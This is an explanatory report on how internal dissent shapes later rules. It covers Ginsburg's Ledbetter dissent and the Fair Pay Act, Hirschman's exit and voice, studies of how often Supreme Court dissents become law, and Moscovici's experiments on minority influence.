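# How internal dissent shapes safety decisions and later standards

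## What is internal dissent, and how can it change a later rule?

Internal dissent is an objection to a decision or policy by a member of the organisation that makes it. The objector may be a judge who is outvoted, or an engineer who thinks a launch is unsafe. Many objections change nothing, but occasionally one later becomes the rule. In May 2007 the US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Lilly Ledbetter, a manager at the tyre maker Goodyear, had complained too late about being paid less than her male colleagues for years. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, and in January 2009 Congress wrote her view of the deadline into law.

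The justices disagreed about when the time limit for filing a discrimination charge begins. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, gives an employee 180 days to file (300 in some states). The majority counted from the employer's original decision to pay Ledbetter less, while Ginsburg counted from each pay cheque. According to NWSidebar's *I Dissent* (2020), a tribute on a bar association's blog, Ginsburg saw unequal pay as a recurring act whose effect builds up over time, as it did for Ledbetter, who started at the same pay as the men in 1979 and fell behind one raise at a time.

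In this report, *voice* means objecting while staying in the organisation, as Ginsburg did. *Exit* means leaving because of the disagreement, either silently or with a public explanation. *Whistleblowing* means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, either inside the organisation, such as an internal auditor, or outside it, such as a regulator. Whistleblowers may still belong to the organisation or may have left. *Retaliation* means punishing someone for dissenting, for example by dismissal, demotion or loss of pay. Ginsburg had little reason to fear retaliation because federal judges hold office for life and Congress cannot cut their salaries, but engineers and company staff have much less protection.

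A *standard* is a rule that binds or guides later decisions, such as a statute, regulation, court precedent, technical requirement or published company policy. One such policy is a *frontier safety framework*, in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it then requires.

A dissent can succeed through adoption or vindication, which people often confuse. *Adoption* means that a later decision-maker takes over the dissenter's conclusion or reasoning. *Vindication* means that later events or evidence show the dissenter was right, whether or not anyone adopts the view. Congress adopted Ginsburg's view of the deadline, but it's much less clear that anything vindicated it. Andrew Grossman (2009), in *The Ledbetter Act*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the Court had followed longstanding precedent and the intentions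 of the Congress that passed Title VII. If so, Congress adopted Ginsburg's view even though she was wrong about the old text. The House Committee on Education and Labor took the opposite view in *Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of 2007* (2007), its report on an earlier version of the bill, which it described as restoring prior law. No later event could settle that disagreement, whereas an engineer's prediction that a part will crack under load can be checked by seeing whether it does.

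### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman brought the terms "exit" and "voice" into general use with *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how customers and members respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit), which managers notice through falling sales or staff departures, or they can stay and complain to try to get the problem fixed (voice). Economists had mostly studied exit and political scientists had mostly studied voice, and Hirschman wanted to explain both together.

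When people leave, managers may have little idea why. *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, an essay on Hirschman's ideas, calls voice, or speaking up, "rich in information" by comparison. The essay adds that voice takes away a firm's easy option of losing its most demanding customers.

Hirschman claimed that easy exit can weaken voice. The people who care most about quality notice a decline first. If a good alternative is close by, they take it, and the organisation loses the members who would have complained hardest and with the most knowledge. His example was the Nigerian railway, which kept running badly while lorries took its freight. The shippers who might have forced an improvement had moved to the roads. Public money covered the railway's losses, so their departure put too little pressure on it to improve.

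Hirschman also thought that managers listen more to someone who could leave, so an organisation shouldn't stop its members from leaving. On his account, voice works best when exit is possible but not too tempting. Loyalty helps because a loyal member puts off leaving and uses the time to object, but can still threaten to go. Loyalty can also weaken dissent. Hirschman discussed officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in their posts. Their colleagues came to see them as the in-house doubters and discounted their objections because they were predictable.

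The evidence from customers mostly supports Hirschman. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, matched tweets to major US airlines with the airlines' daily punctuality. Complaints rose when flights ran late, and rose more in markets where the airline operated a larger share of the flights and passengers had fewer alternatives. Airlines were also more likely to reply in those markets. Beard, Macher and Mayo, in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, showed that in theory competition could either increase or reduce complaints, then found considerable support for Hirschman in data on local telephone service. These results apply only loosely to employees, because an engineer who objects may lose a job, a risk passengers don't face when they tweet about a delay.

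In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, leaders who make it harder for members to leave can concede less to them, but they also make it more likely that the members will speak up together. Whether leaders want to restrict exit depends on which effect is larger. By the same logic, a firm that makes resignation expensive may keep its critics on staff and give them a reason to organise.

Exit and voice can work together. Hirschman (1993) recounted how private emigration and public protest combined to bring down East Germany's communist regime in 1989, although people had earlier experienced them mainly as alternatives. A resignation with a public explanation combines the two on a small scale. The objector gives up any further say inside the organization but discloses the reasons that a silent departure would hide.

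Procedural rules can also push employees to report a problem outside the organization instead of raising it internally. The House Committee on Education and Labor pointed out that the *Ledbetter* ruling had this effect. An employee who missed the 180-day deadline lost her claim, but one who complained to her employer before she had grounds for a reasonable belief that it was breaking the law had no protection if it fired her. The committee concluded that her safest course was to say nothing at work and go straight to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles these charges.

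### From objection to rule

An objection that loses has to get through several steps before it becomes a rule. In Ginsburg's case they went like this:

1. Someone objects. Ginsburg dissented on 29 May 2007.
2. The objection goes on record. The Court publishes dissents together with its rulings, and Ginsburg also read hers aloud from the bench, remarking that the ball was in Congress's court.
3. An event or a change of personnel reopens the question. The House committee held a hearing on the ruling two weeks later, but President Bush vowed to veto the resulting bill, according to Speaker Pelosi's office, in *House Debates Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of 2007*. The way opened when Barack Obama took office in January 2009.
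4. A body with power takes up the view. Both houses of Congress passed the bill that month.
5. Somebody writes a text. Under the *Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of 2009*, each payment that results from a discriminatory pay decision is a fresh violation. Congress backdated the Act to 28 May 2007, the day before the ruling.

Changes of personnel mattered a lot to the outcome, while Ginsburg's argument hardly changed between her dissent and the later statute. Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote the majority opinion, had recently succeeded Sandra Day O'Connor, and The New York Times reported that she would almost certainly have voted the other way. Without his appointment, Ginsburg's position would probably have been the majority's. An election later helped to make it a statute.

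Outside the courts, an objection can be lost much earlier. If an engineer objects in a meeting and nobody writes it down, a later manager or investigator may find no trace of it. Some organisations therefore run a *dissent channel*, an official procedure that records an objection and obliges someone to answer it. Even with that record, reopening the question still depends on an event or new people.

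Four kinds of body can take up a losing view, and they differ in what they have to admit and whom they can bind. The body that rejected the view may later adopt it. Judges have long written dissents in that hope, and Gaffney's *The Importance of Dissent and the Imperative of Judicial Civility* opens with a line by Charles Evans Hughes, later Chief Justice, that a dissent appeals "to the intelligence of a future day". A court that changes its mind has to say that its earlier ruling was wrong, or at least that it no longer holds. A higher authority can adopt the view more easily because it is correcting somebody else's mistake, as when a supreme court sides with the dissenter on an appeal court, or a board sides with an engineer against the managers.

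A legislature or regulator can change the rule for everyone at once, without deciding whether the original decision was correct when made. Congress had already done this on a closely related question. In *Lorance v. AT&T Technologies*, the Supreme Court had held that the time limit for challenging a discriminatory seniority system ran from the day the employer adopted it, and Congress reversed that rule in 1991. Finally, a rival organisation can write the dissenter's view into its own policy, perhaps after hiring the person who left over it. The policy binds only the rival, but it shows everyone else that the rule is workable. A dissenter who leaves may therefore spread an idea that they could not get accepted by arguing from within.

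### Three tests of influence

Anyone who claims that a dissent influenced a later rule should be able to show that the objection came before the event that reopened the question, that the later text or its drafters drew on the objection, and that the change would have been less likely without it. This evidence matters because people are quick to credit whoever asked for a change before it was made.

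The date of a dissent is easy to check when it is a published opinion, but often hard to check otherwise. After an accident, many people sincerely remember having had doubts, so a dated memo is better evidence than a recollection.

*Ledbetter* offers unusually good evidence that drafters used the dissent. The House committee's report repeatedly draws on Ginsburg's opinion for the point that employees often work for years before they learn of a pay gap, for the legal defences that protect employers against stale claims, and for what Congress had meant to achieve in 1991. Deborah Brake, a law professor who testified for a change in the law, told the University of Pittsburgh's University Times that Congress had called the hearing in response to the ruling "and specifically Justice Ginsburg's dissent". George Miller, who chaired the committee and sponsored the bill, also praised the dissent in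 *Chairman Miller Statement at Committee Hearing on Justice Denied*. Yet the Act's findings criticize the ruling without mentioning Ginsburg, so someone who read only the statute would miss the connection. Readers will miss similar connections in many regulations and company policies whose drafting papers stay private.

The third test is much harder, and *Ledbetter* looks weaker on it. Federal appeal courts in several parts of the country had applied the pay-cheque rule for years before Ginsburg's dissent, as the committee's own survey of the case law showed. The EEOC had included it in its compliance manual and had filed a brief supporting Ledbetter in the court below. Congress had also reversed the Court on a similar point sixteen years earlier. Given that history, a Democratic House might well have tried to overturn even a unanimous ruling. Brake and Miller both wanted the law changed,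 so they would naturally quote a Supreme Court justice who agreed with them, whether or not she had persuaded them.

Still, Miller introduced the bill on 22 June, twenty-four days after the ruling. A public invitation from the bench, with the legal argument already worked out, probably sped this up and made the eventual Act somewhat more likely, but saying that the dissent caused the law would be an overstatement.

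### Why famous cases mislead

*Supreme Court dissents' role in shaping our laws* (Boden and Slattery, 2020) quotes Ginsburg on the American "tradition" of dissents that become the law of the land. The Gallagher Law Library (2011) reports that she told an audience in 2011 that a dissent wins over the court only "on rare occasions". The two statements are compatible because a tradition can consist of a few cases that every law student knows, while dissents that were wrong, or right but without influence, are rarely taught.

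Even a complete collection of published dissents leaves out the disagreements that judges kept to themselves. Ginsburg wrote that she would dissent when important matters were at stake, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ginsburg on Dissenting Opinions* (2010). She was following Justice Louis Brandeis, who advised that in most matters it is more important to settle the law than to settle it correctly.

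The distortion is probably worse with safety warnings, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an agency's staff raise 1,000 objections over a decade. Managers accept 300, change their plans, and nothing goes wrong. They overrule the other 700. Of those, 35 were correct, and 20 of the 35 are followed by an accident serious enough for a public inquiry. The public hears 20 stories, and in every one the dissenter was right and the managers refused to listen. But managers accepted 30% of all objections, and only 5% of the ones they overruled were correct.

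The stories make dissenters seem right more often than they are. They also leave out the objections that worked, because when someone heeds a warning in time, there is no accident to investigate. To estimate how often dissenters are right or how often their objections work, a researcher has to start with every objection in some period, including the trivial and mistaken ones, and track what happened after each one. Few organisations keep such a list. Appeal courts come closest, since they publish their dissents next to the rulings.

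## How often do judges' dissents become law?

Judges' dissents very rarely become law, going by the US Supreme Court, whose published opinions make it the easiest court to check. By a rough estimate, one dissent in 250 later supplies the reasoning for a decision that overrules the original case. Others become law through an amendment, a statute, or a later majority that uses the idea without crediting the dissent, and those are much harder to count.

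The nine justices vote in private after hearing oral argument. One justice in the majority drafts and circulates an opinion, and the others ask for changes, sign it, or announce that they will write separately. Any justice who still disagrees with the result can publish a dissent. Lower courts have to follow the majority's ruling but can ignore the dissent. Later judges may borrow from a dissent without having to acknowledge it.

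### Most dissents are never cited

Researchers usually measure an opinion's influence by counting the later opinions that cite it. Epstein, Landes and Posner did this in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* for Supreme Court decisions from the 1963, 1980 and 1990 terms. Of these cases, 206 had exactly one dissenting opinion, and the Court never cited 175 (85%) of those dissents. The Court cited the average dissent 0.24 times and the average majority opinion in the same cases 7.81 times. Federal appeal courts, one level down, cited the average dissent 1.54 times and the average majority opinion 145 times.

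Dissents in the appeal courts did even worse. Epstein and colleagues looked at 80 from around 1990. Judges in the same circuit (the region an appeal court covers) never cited 72 of them, and judges in other circuits never cited 75.

Citation counts can overstate or understate a dissent's influence. Krishnakumar (2000), in *On the Evolution of the Canonical Dissent*, found 20 later cases that refer to Justice Hugo Black's 1947 dissent in *Adamson v. California*, but in 15 of them Black was restating his own position. A court can also adopt a dissent's argument without citing anyone. Citations can also take decades to appear. By Krishnakumar's count, no justice cited Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent in *Lochner v. New York*, the 1905 case that struck down a limit on bakers' working hours, until 1947, or John Marshall Harlan's 1896 dissent against racial segregation in *Plessy v. Ferguson* until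 1961. The dissents from the 1990 term were only about twenty years old when Epstein and colleagues did their count, so a few of the 175 may yet gain influence.

An appeal-court dissent can also be a signal to the Supreme Court, which chooses its cases and refuses nearly all of them. Epstein and colleagues compared 650 petitions that the Court granted in its 1986 to 1993 terms with a random sample of 705 that it refused. The chance of a hearing was 1.7% when the appeal judges had been unanimous and 9.0% when one had dissented.

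That comparison doesn't control for other factors. When appeal courts contradict each other on a question, a case about it is more likely to divide the judges and more likely to interest the Supreme Court, so the apparent effect of a dissent may come from the underlying conflict. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge this and point to studies with more controls that also found an effect. But the Court still refused 91% of the cases with a dissent, and agreeing to hear a case doesn't mean siding with the dissenter.

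### Why judges keep disagreements to themselves

With so little to gain from dissenting, it makes sense that many judges don't do it. Epstein and colleagues call this reluctance *dissent aversion*, and it can lead a judge who disagrees with the majority to sign its opinion anyway. Writing a dissent is optional work, and it makes more work for the author of the majority opinion, who has to answer it. In the appeal courts, majority opinions were about 1,400 words longer when a judge dissented, after adjustments for the circuit, its caseload and the type of case. The average opinion was about 3,500 words. Colleagues may resent the extra work and be less accommodating next time.

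Dissents appeared in 62% of Supreme Court cases but in only 8% of published appeal-court decisions. Some of that gap is arithmetic, because nine people are less likely to agree than three. Suppose each of *n* judges independently has a probability *p* of voting for the side that brought the appeal, and let *d* be the share of disagreements that judges are willing to publish. The chance of at least one dissent is then

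P = *d* × [1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The bracketed term is the chance that the vote isn't unanimous. With *p* = 0.7, it is 0.63 for three judges and 0.96 for nine. With *p* = 0.9, where most cases are easy, it is 0.27 and 0.61. Tripling the number of judges can at most triple this term, yet the real gap in dissent rates is nearly eightfold. So appeal judges must be publishing a smaller share of their disagreements or hearing easier cases, and probably both. Epstein and colleagues try to adjust for easier cases by leaving out unpublished appeal decisions, which tend to be routine. That helps, but the Supreme Court picks its cases partly because they're hard.

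Workload seems to have a large effect on how often judges dissent, and at least some dissents go unwritten because judges are busy. Across the circuits between 1990 and 2006, having 10% more cases per judge was associated with a dissent rate about 7% lower, and having 10% more judges with a rate about 6.5% higher. After Congress divided the large Fifth Circuit in two in the early 1980s, its dissent rate fell from 3.6% to 1.7%. Caseloads had risen sharply, and when Epstein and colleagues included both caseload and the number of judges in a regression, only caseload made a significant difference. Ten of the court's 25 judges had arrived only in 1980, so for most of the period before the split it had been nearly as small as it was afterward.

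A judge can also win by threatening to dissent. If two judges mildly prefer one outcome and the third strongly prefers the other, one of the two may give way to avoid a dissent. The third judge then gets the result, and nobody publishes a dissent. Epstein and colleagues think this helps explain why panels of judges appointed by presidents of different parties vote differently from panels whose judges were all appointed by presidents of the same party.

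Supreme Court justices also bargain over opinions while drafts are circulating. Benjamin and Desmarais's *Standing the Test of Time* cites research on Justice William Brennan's files showing that in 23% of cases between 1969 and 1986 some justice sent the author a note asking for a specific change. The chance of another draft was 90% before the author had five votes and 69% afterwards. William Rehnquist, later Chief Justice, compared making further concessions after securing five votes to "leaving cash on the table". An objector therefore has the most influence while the author still needs a vote. Published dissents express the disagreements that remain after this bargaining, so their poor record of becoming law understates how often disagreement among judges changes a ruling.

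### When the Court overrules itself

The Court usually has to overrule a decision for the dissent to openly become law, and it doesn't do so often. Of the 7,181 cases that Benjamin and Desmarais collected from the 1953 to 2008 terms, the Court had overruled about 3% by the end of the period.

Between 1945 and about 2010, the Supreme Court overruled a number of its own post-war decisions. Pairing each overruling decision with every dissent published in the earlier case gives 180 pairs with enough information to analyse. The overruling majority cited the old dissent in 74 pairs (41%) and cited it approvingly in 46 (26%). It adopted the dissent's reasoning in at least 15 (8%), and said so explicitly in at least nine of those (5% of all pairs). The Court therefore usually writes its own explanation for overruling a decision, rather than adopting the reasoning of an earlier dissent.

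Some of the approving citations credit a dissent's prediction without adopting its argument. In *California v. Acevedo* (1991), the Court dropped its separate rules for searching a car and searching a container inside it, and remarked that those rules had proved as confusing as the dissenters had predicted in 1979. Such fairly clear vindication is unusual in law. A few citations are hostile. In *Vieth v. Jubelirer* (2004), a case about politically drawn electoral districts, four justices rejected both an earlier ruling and the alternative test Justice Lewis Powell had proposed in dissent.

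Every pair begins with a case that the Court overruled, so these shares leave out the thousands of dissents from decisions that still stand and don't measure a dissent's overall chance of winning. The 8% is how often the Court adopts a given dissent once it has overruled the decision. To get the chance that a new dissent will become law, one has to multiply that figure by the chance that the Court will overrule the decision.

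About 62% of Supreme Court cases had a dissent, and the Court overruled about 3% of all cases. If every overruled case had a dissent, the Court overruled about 5% (3/62) of the cases with dissents. Multiplying 5% by 8% gives 0.4%, or one dissent in 250. The rate for explicit adoption is about one in 400.

This estimate combines two samples that cover slightly different years. Some overruled decisions must have been unanimous, which would lower the figure, and recent decisions have had little time to be overruled, which would raise it. The true figure could easily be twice or half as high, but it won't be 10%. Overruling can take decades. The Court overruled *International Salt*, an antitrust decision, 59 years after Felix Frankfurter's 1947 dissent, but it overruled a few other decisions only one year after the dissents.

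### What makes a dissent useful to a later court

Political closeness had the clearest effect on citation among the 180 pairs. Political scientists place justices on a left-right scale by analysing how they vote. When the middle member of the new majority and the middle member of the old dissenters were at the same point on this scale, the chance of a citation was about 50%, compared with about 35% when they were one unit apart.

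How a dissent was written also mattered, though less. New majorities were less likely to cite dissents with long words and sentences. They were more likely to cite a politically close dissent if courts had kept using the precedents it relied on. The number of precedents in a dissent had no reliable effect on whether a new majority cited it, but when a politically distant majority did cite a dissent, it spent more words on one that relied on many precedents. Perhaps judges need to work through the case law unless they share the dissenter's outlook, in which case they can simply point to the opinion.

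The evidence that distinctive language makes a dissent influential is mostly anecdotal, though people often give that explanation. Later justices have kept quoting certain phrases, such as Louis Brandeis's "right to be let alone" from his dissent in the 1928 wiretapping case *Olmstead v. United States*. Krishnakumar doubts that style explains much. Justices seldom cite Harlan Fiske Stone's eloquent 1940 dissent in *Minersville v. Gobitis*, which defended children who refused to salute the flag, but they often cite a rather dry 1961 dissent by the second Justice Harlan, grandson of the Justice Harlan who dissented in *Plessy*. A good phrase probably helps judges who already want to adopt the idea.

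Decisions with narrow majorities are more likely to be overruled. Justice Antonin Scalia thought that dissents in five-to-four cases were the most likely to be vindicated, which is nearly true by definition, since a single changed vote is enough. Across 5,793 cases, Benjamin and Desmarais estimated that each additional justice in the majority was associated with a roughly 19% lower chance of the decision being overruled. For majorities of the same size, the chance was 50% to 70% lower when the justices' political views varied widely than when they were all alike. They can't tell whether later judges respect a politically mixed majority or whether the compromises needed to form one leave less to object to.

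A judge who is considering a dissent faces an awkward choice. Joining the majority in return for changes gets the judge part of what they want now, but makes the rest of the ruling harder to overturn. Refusing leaves a ruling with a narrower majority, which a future court is more likely to overrule, though the odds are still poor.

### Four ways a losing view became law

| Dissent | What changed the rule | Wait | Credit to the dissenter |
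|---|---|---|---|
| Stevens, *Bowers* (1986) | The same court, in *Lawrence* (2003) | 17 years | Explicit |
| Harlan, *Pollock* (1895) | The Sixteenth Amendment (1913) | 18 years | None in the text |
| Ginsburg, *Ledbetter* (2007) | An Act of Congress (2009) | 20 months | None in the text |
| Field, *Slaughter-House* (1873) | The same court, by the time of *Lochner* (1905) | About 30 years | Almost none |

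*Bowers v. Hardwick* allowed Georgia to treat gay sex as a crime. Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that a majority's moral disapproval isn't a sufficient reason for a law, and that the Constitution's guarantee of liberty covers intimate choices by unmarried as well as married people. When the Court overruled *Bowers* in *Lawrence v. Texas*, Justice Anthony Kennedy quoted both propositions and wrote that Stevens's analysis "should have been controlling in *Bowers* and should control here". The Court fully adopted the dissent's conclusion and reasoning, and said that *Bowers* had been wrong from the start.

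In *Pollock v. Farmers' Loan & Trust Co.* the Court struck down a federal tax on income from property. The elder Harlan, one of the dissenters, thought the Constitution already allowed the tax. The Sixteenth Amendment gave Congress the power explicitly, so it no longer mattered whether he had read the original text correctly. Krishnakumar found almost no later citations of his opinion. Much the same happened to the dissents in *Dred Scott*, the 1857 ruling that Black Americans could not be citizens, after the Fourteenth Amendment reversed it following the Civil War. An amendment is the most secure victory a dissenter can have, since no later court can overrule it. But it needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and afterwards lawyers cite the amendment instead of the dissent.

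Ginsburg's dissent in *Ledbetter* needed only an ordinary act of Congress to become law, because the case was about the meaning of a statute. Such an act could not have reversed a ruling based on the Constitution. Benjamin and Desmarais found that the Court was about 30% less likely to overrule its decisions about statutes than its other decisions, perhaps because justices leave statutory mistakes for Congress to fix. A dissenter in a statutory case therefore has more reason to address legislators than future justices.

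The two routes can also overlap. Congress restricted wiretapping by statute in 1934, six years after Brandeis's dissent in *Olmstead*, but the Court didn't overrule the constitutional holding until *Katz v. United States* in 1967. The dissent's success could therefore be dated to either year.

Justice Stephen Field dissented in the *Slaughter-House Cases*, arguing that the Fourteenth Amendment protected a person's right to follow a trade and that Louisiana therefore couldn't give one company a monopoly over slaughtering in New Orleans. By the time of *Lochner*, the Court was striking down economic regulation to protect liberty of contract, which was close to what Field had wanted. It relied on a different clause of the same amendment, and so avoided admitting that *Slaughter-House* was wrong. Krishnakumar found only two opinions from the Court's older cases that cite Field's *Slaughter-House*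 dissent as authority, and one that cites his similar dissent in *Munn v. Illinois*, a case about price regulation. Lower courts quoted him more freely, so judges clearly knew his argument.

In 1937 the Court abandoned this approach to economic regulation, and Field's position lost for a second time. His dissents would have seemed prophetic in 1910, but by 1940 lawyers were treating that line of cases as one of the Court's great mistakes.

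### New judges or better arguments?

A cynical reading is that dissenters' arguments don't matter, because presidents appoint new justices and the new majority rules as it would have without the dissent.

The voting record in several of the most important reversals fits that reading very well. None of the five justices who overruled *Bowers* had voted for it. Stevens had dissented, and the other four joined the Court afterwards. Sandra Day O'Connor, who had voted with the *Bowers* majority, agreed in 2003 that the Texas law was invalid but refused to overrule *Bowers*. *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, which ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, has the same pattern in the opposite political direction. Of the five justices who voted to overrule *Roe v. Wade*, Clarence Thomas had dissented when the Court reaffirmed *Roe* in 1992, and the other four joined the Court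 later.

The pattern is old. In 1870 the Court held in *Hepburn v. Griswold* that Congress couldn't force creditors to accept paper money for existing debts. The following year, two new justices joined the three dissenters to reverse the ruling. Every remaining justice voted as before. Krishnakumar notes that the new majority opinion echoed Justice Samuel Miller's dissent but didn't mention it. The majority instead explained that the first decision had come from a court with too few members.

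Benjamin and Desmarais found fewer overrulings when more of the original majority stayed on the Court. But their measure is an average over all the years up to 2008, so it can't show that the departures came before the overruling. They detected no effect on overruling from the political distance between the original majority and the centre of the later Court, although earlier research had found one.

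The appointing president's party is a poor guide too. Republican presidents appointed Stevens, Kennedy and David Souter, three of the five justices who overruled *Bowers*.

The flag-salute cases are harder for the cynic to explain. In *Gobitis* (1940) the justices voted eight to one that schools could expel children who refused to salute, with only Stone dissenting. Three years later, in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette*, they ruled the other way by six to three. The majority consisted of Stone, two new justices, and Hugo Black, William Douglas and Frank Murphy, who had voted against Stone in 1940 and changed their minds. Both groups were needed for a majority, because Stone's side would have had only four votes without the new justices and three without those who changed their minds.

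Appointments alone don't explain why the Court upheld a minimum wage for women in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* in 1937, overruling a 1923 precedent. Franklin Roosevelt didn't appoint his first justice until that August. The Depression and the landslide election of 1936 are more plausible causes than justices suddenly being persuaded by old dissents, so the case supports an explanation based on politics in the broad sense over the simpler one based on personnel.

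The best evidence that a dissent's argument helps it become law comes from dissents that judges used before the Court adopted their position. Krishnakumar counts eleven citations of Brandeis's *Olmstead* dissent between 1945 and 1967, while the decision he had opposed was still good law. Holmes and Brandeis's free speech opinions from the 1920s and just before also appeared in the Court's opinions from the 1940s, before the Court adopted their approach in 1969. Many of those early citations were in dissents and concurrences, and some majorities quoted the two men while ruling against the speaker. Even so, judges tested the language on new facts for decades, and by the time the Court formally changed the rule, it could treat the old one as already partly abandoned.

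The cynical claim is about right for *Lawrence*, *Dobbs* and the paper-money cases, but wrong as a general rule. New appointments often determine whether the Court will reopen a question. A dissent can then give the new majority tested reasons, and occasionally it persuades a judge who took part in the original decision. Researchers can't cleanly separate these effects using court records, because they can't rerun a case with the same judges and no dissent. Laboratory experiments on persuasion can come closer to that comparison.

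### How dissents become famous

The dissents that every American law student reads are a separate group from those that changed the law. Krishnakumar calls a dissent canonical if later Supreme Court opinions have cited it favourably at least ten times. She chose ten because the numbers drop sharply below it. She started from a list of dissents that were already famous or vindicated, so we can't tell from her work how common canonical dissents are, but it's better at showing when they became famous.

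By her account, none did before the New Deal of the 1930s. Until then, the Court disliked praising old dissents because doing so meant admitting it had been wrong. When the *Lochner* approach collapsed, the Court could no longer avoid that admission. Progressive writers had been promoting Holmes and Brandeis for years, and justices now began to quote the two men's dissents.

In Krishnakumar's account, later judges use these opinions in two main ways, one of which is as a warning. Justices quote Holmes's dissent in *Lochner* to tell each other not to read their own economic theories into the Constitution. They began doing so about a decade after the Court had dropped the doctrine, so the citations can't have caused that change. Frequent citation of Harlan's dissent in *Plessy* also came after the law had changed, beginning only in the late 1980s. *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the decision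 that ended legal segregation in schools, doesn't mention him. The justices in *Brown* may well have read his dissent and been moved by it, but their opinion contains no evidence of this.

Other dissents supply ideas that judges later use to develop new rights. Judges took Brandeis's "right to be let alone" from a case about telephone taps and applied it to contraception and drug testing, among other things. Later uses can differ greatly from the original dispute. Since the 1980s, some justices have used Harlan's line that the Constitution is "color-blind" to argue against affirmative action, a policy that didn't exist when he wrote it in 1896.

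Judges famous for their dissents also had more mixed records than their reputations suggest, and a judge who was right in one dissent could be badly wrong in another case. Admirers called Brandeis the spiritual father of the New Deal, although he disliked many of its policies. Harlan, celebrated for his dissent in *Plessy*, was openly hostile to Chinese immigrants. Holmes and Brandeis both voted to uphold convictions for speaking against the First World War before they became known for defending free speech.

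In 2000, Krishnakumar made a prediction that is rare in this field. She expected the next canonical dissents to come from morally charged cases, and gave *Bowers*, *Roe* and a death-penalty ruling as examples. The Court has since overruled the first two, and each time the majority quoted an old dissent with approval. She was less specific about which side would win, and few people in 2000 would have guessed that both cases would be overruled.

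### A court that publishes no dissents

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for all member states, doesn't allow its judges to publish dissents. They deliberate in secret and issue a single judgment, without disclosing how they voted.

This removes some of the pressures that discourage American judges from dissenting. Disagreeing in private does not publicly embarrass colleagues, and the judges can bargain over the text until all of them can accept it. Privacy may also protect judges from their own governments, which decide whether to propose them for another six-year term. If outsiders knew the votes, a judge who ruled against the home country might not be proposed again.

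But the losing argument then has no official text that a later court could quote. The nearest substitute is the opinion of an Advocate General, an officer of the court who, in many of the harder cases, publishes a recommended answer before the judges decide. If the judges reject the recommendation, it stays on the record much as a dissent would, and lawyers can use it in later cases. But the Advocate General writes before the ruling and so can't point out what is wrong with the reasoning the judges chose.

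The court sometimes reverses its own rulings. In *Akrich* (2003) it held that a spouse from outside the EU could rely on EU residence rights only after living lawfully in a member state. In *Metock* (2008) it dropped that condition. Because the court's deliberations are secret, we can't find out whether a judge argued for the *Metock* rule in 2003 and lost, or whether nobody on the bench thought of it until later.

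## What makes a minority view persuasive, at once or years later?

Psychologists study a dissenter's effect by running the same discussion with and without one. Prislin (2022), in *Minority Influence*, counted 271 empirical studies of the subject from 1960 to 2020. A "minority" in this research is one or more people with an unusual opinion, usually without special rank or expertise.

Dissenters in these experiments seldom win much open agreement immediately, but they often make other people think harder about a problem, sometimes even when the dissenters are wrong. Hardly anyone has tested whether dissenters persuade people years later.

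### Calling blue slides green

Social psychologists spent the 1940s to the 1960s mostly studying how groups pull individuals into line. Serge Moscovici, a psychologist in Paris, objected that this couldn't explain how Galileo or the suffragettes ever persuaded anyone, since they had neither numbers nor authority on their side. He thought persistence was the key, and Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) tested the idea with coloured slides. Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues (2016), in *Minority Influence*, and Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, describe the procedure:

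1. Six people took a colour-vision test together and learned that they all had normal sight, so nobody could later blame an odd answer on colour-blindness.
2. The experimenter showed them slides that were all blue and differed only in brightness, and asked for the colour and brightness of each.
3. Two of the six were confederates, meaning that they secretly worked for the experimenter. In some groups they called every slide green. In others they said "green" two-thirds of the time and "blue" for the rest.
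4. Afterwards the four real participants each took what looked like an unrelated test, alone, naming the colours of discs from the blue-green range.

Moscovici and Lage ran the experiment again in 1976 and added groups of four confederates and two participants. The table gives the share of participants' answers that were "green".

| Who called the blue slides green | 1969 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (control groups) | 0.25% | 1.22% |
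| Two of six, inconsistently | 1.25% | 0.75% |
| Two of six, every time | 8.42% | 10.07% |
| Four of six, inconsistently | not tested | 12.07% |
| Four of six, every time | not tested | 40.16% |

In a 1969 experiment, participants agreed with a pair who consistently called slides "green" in about one answer in twelve, and almost never when the pair wavered. According to Macmillan's *7.4 Minority Influence*, a textbook chapter, 32% of the participants who faced the consistent pair said "green" at least once. Those participants therefore did so on roughly a quarter of the slides, on average. An inconsistent majority drew slightly more agreement than a consistent minority, so numbers mattered more than consistency.

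The experiment became famous for its private test, in which people who had sat with the consistent pair called discs green that others still called blue. This shift was more common among those who hadn't said "green" during the group session. In 1976 the consistent majority produced no such shift, although it had changed people's public answers. Moscovici and Personnaz later conceded that participants might simply have picked up the habit of saying "green".

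### One process or two?

Moscovici built *conversion theory* on these results. When most of a group disagrees with someone, that person wonders why they don't see what everyone else sees. They pay attention to the other people and hardly look at the slide again. They may go along in public, but once alone they return to their old judgment.

A minority's answer seems plainly wrong at first. But if the dissenters persist and seem sure of themselves, people start to examine the slide they are judging to check whether the dissenters might be right. This can change what people privately think, though they still avoid agreeing aloud because that would make them deviants too. Moscovici therefore expected a minority to change what people believe without changing what they say in public, and a majority to do the opposite.

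Moscovici and Personnaz tried to show that a minority could alter even what people see. Someone who stares at blue and then looks at a white screen sees a yellow-orange afterimage, while the afterimage of green is red-purple. The 46 women in their experiment didn't know this. They looked at blue slides, and a confederate called every one green. The experimenter told some of the women that 82% of earlier participants had agreed with her and told others that 18% had. Few of the women ever said "green" themselves, but those who thought the confederate held a minority view reported afterimages closer to red-purple, most clearly after she had left the room.

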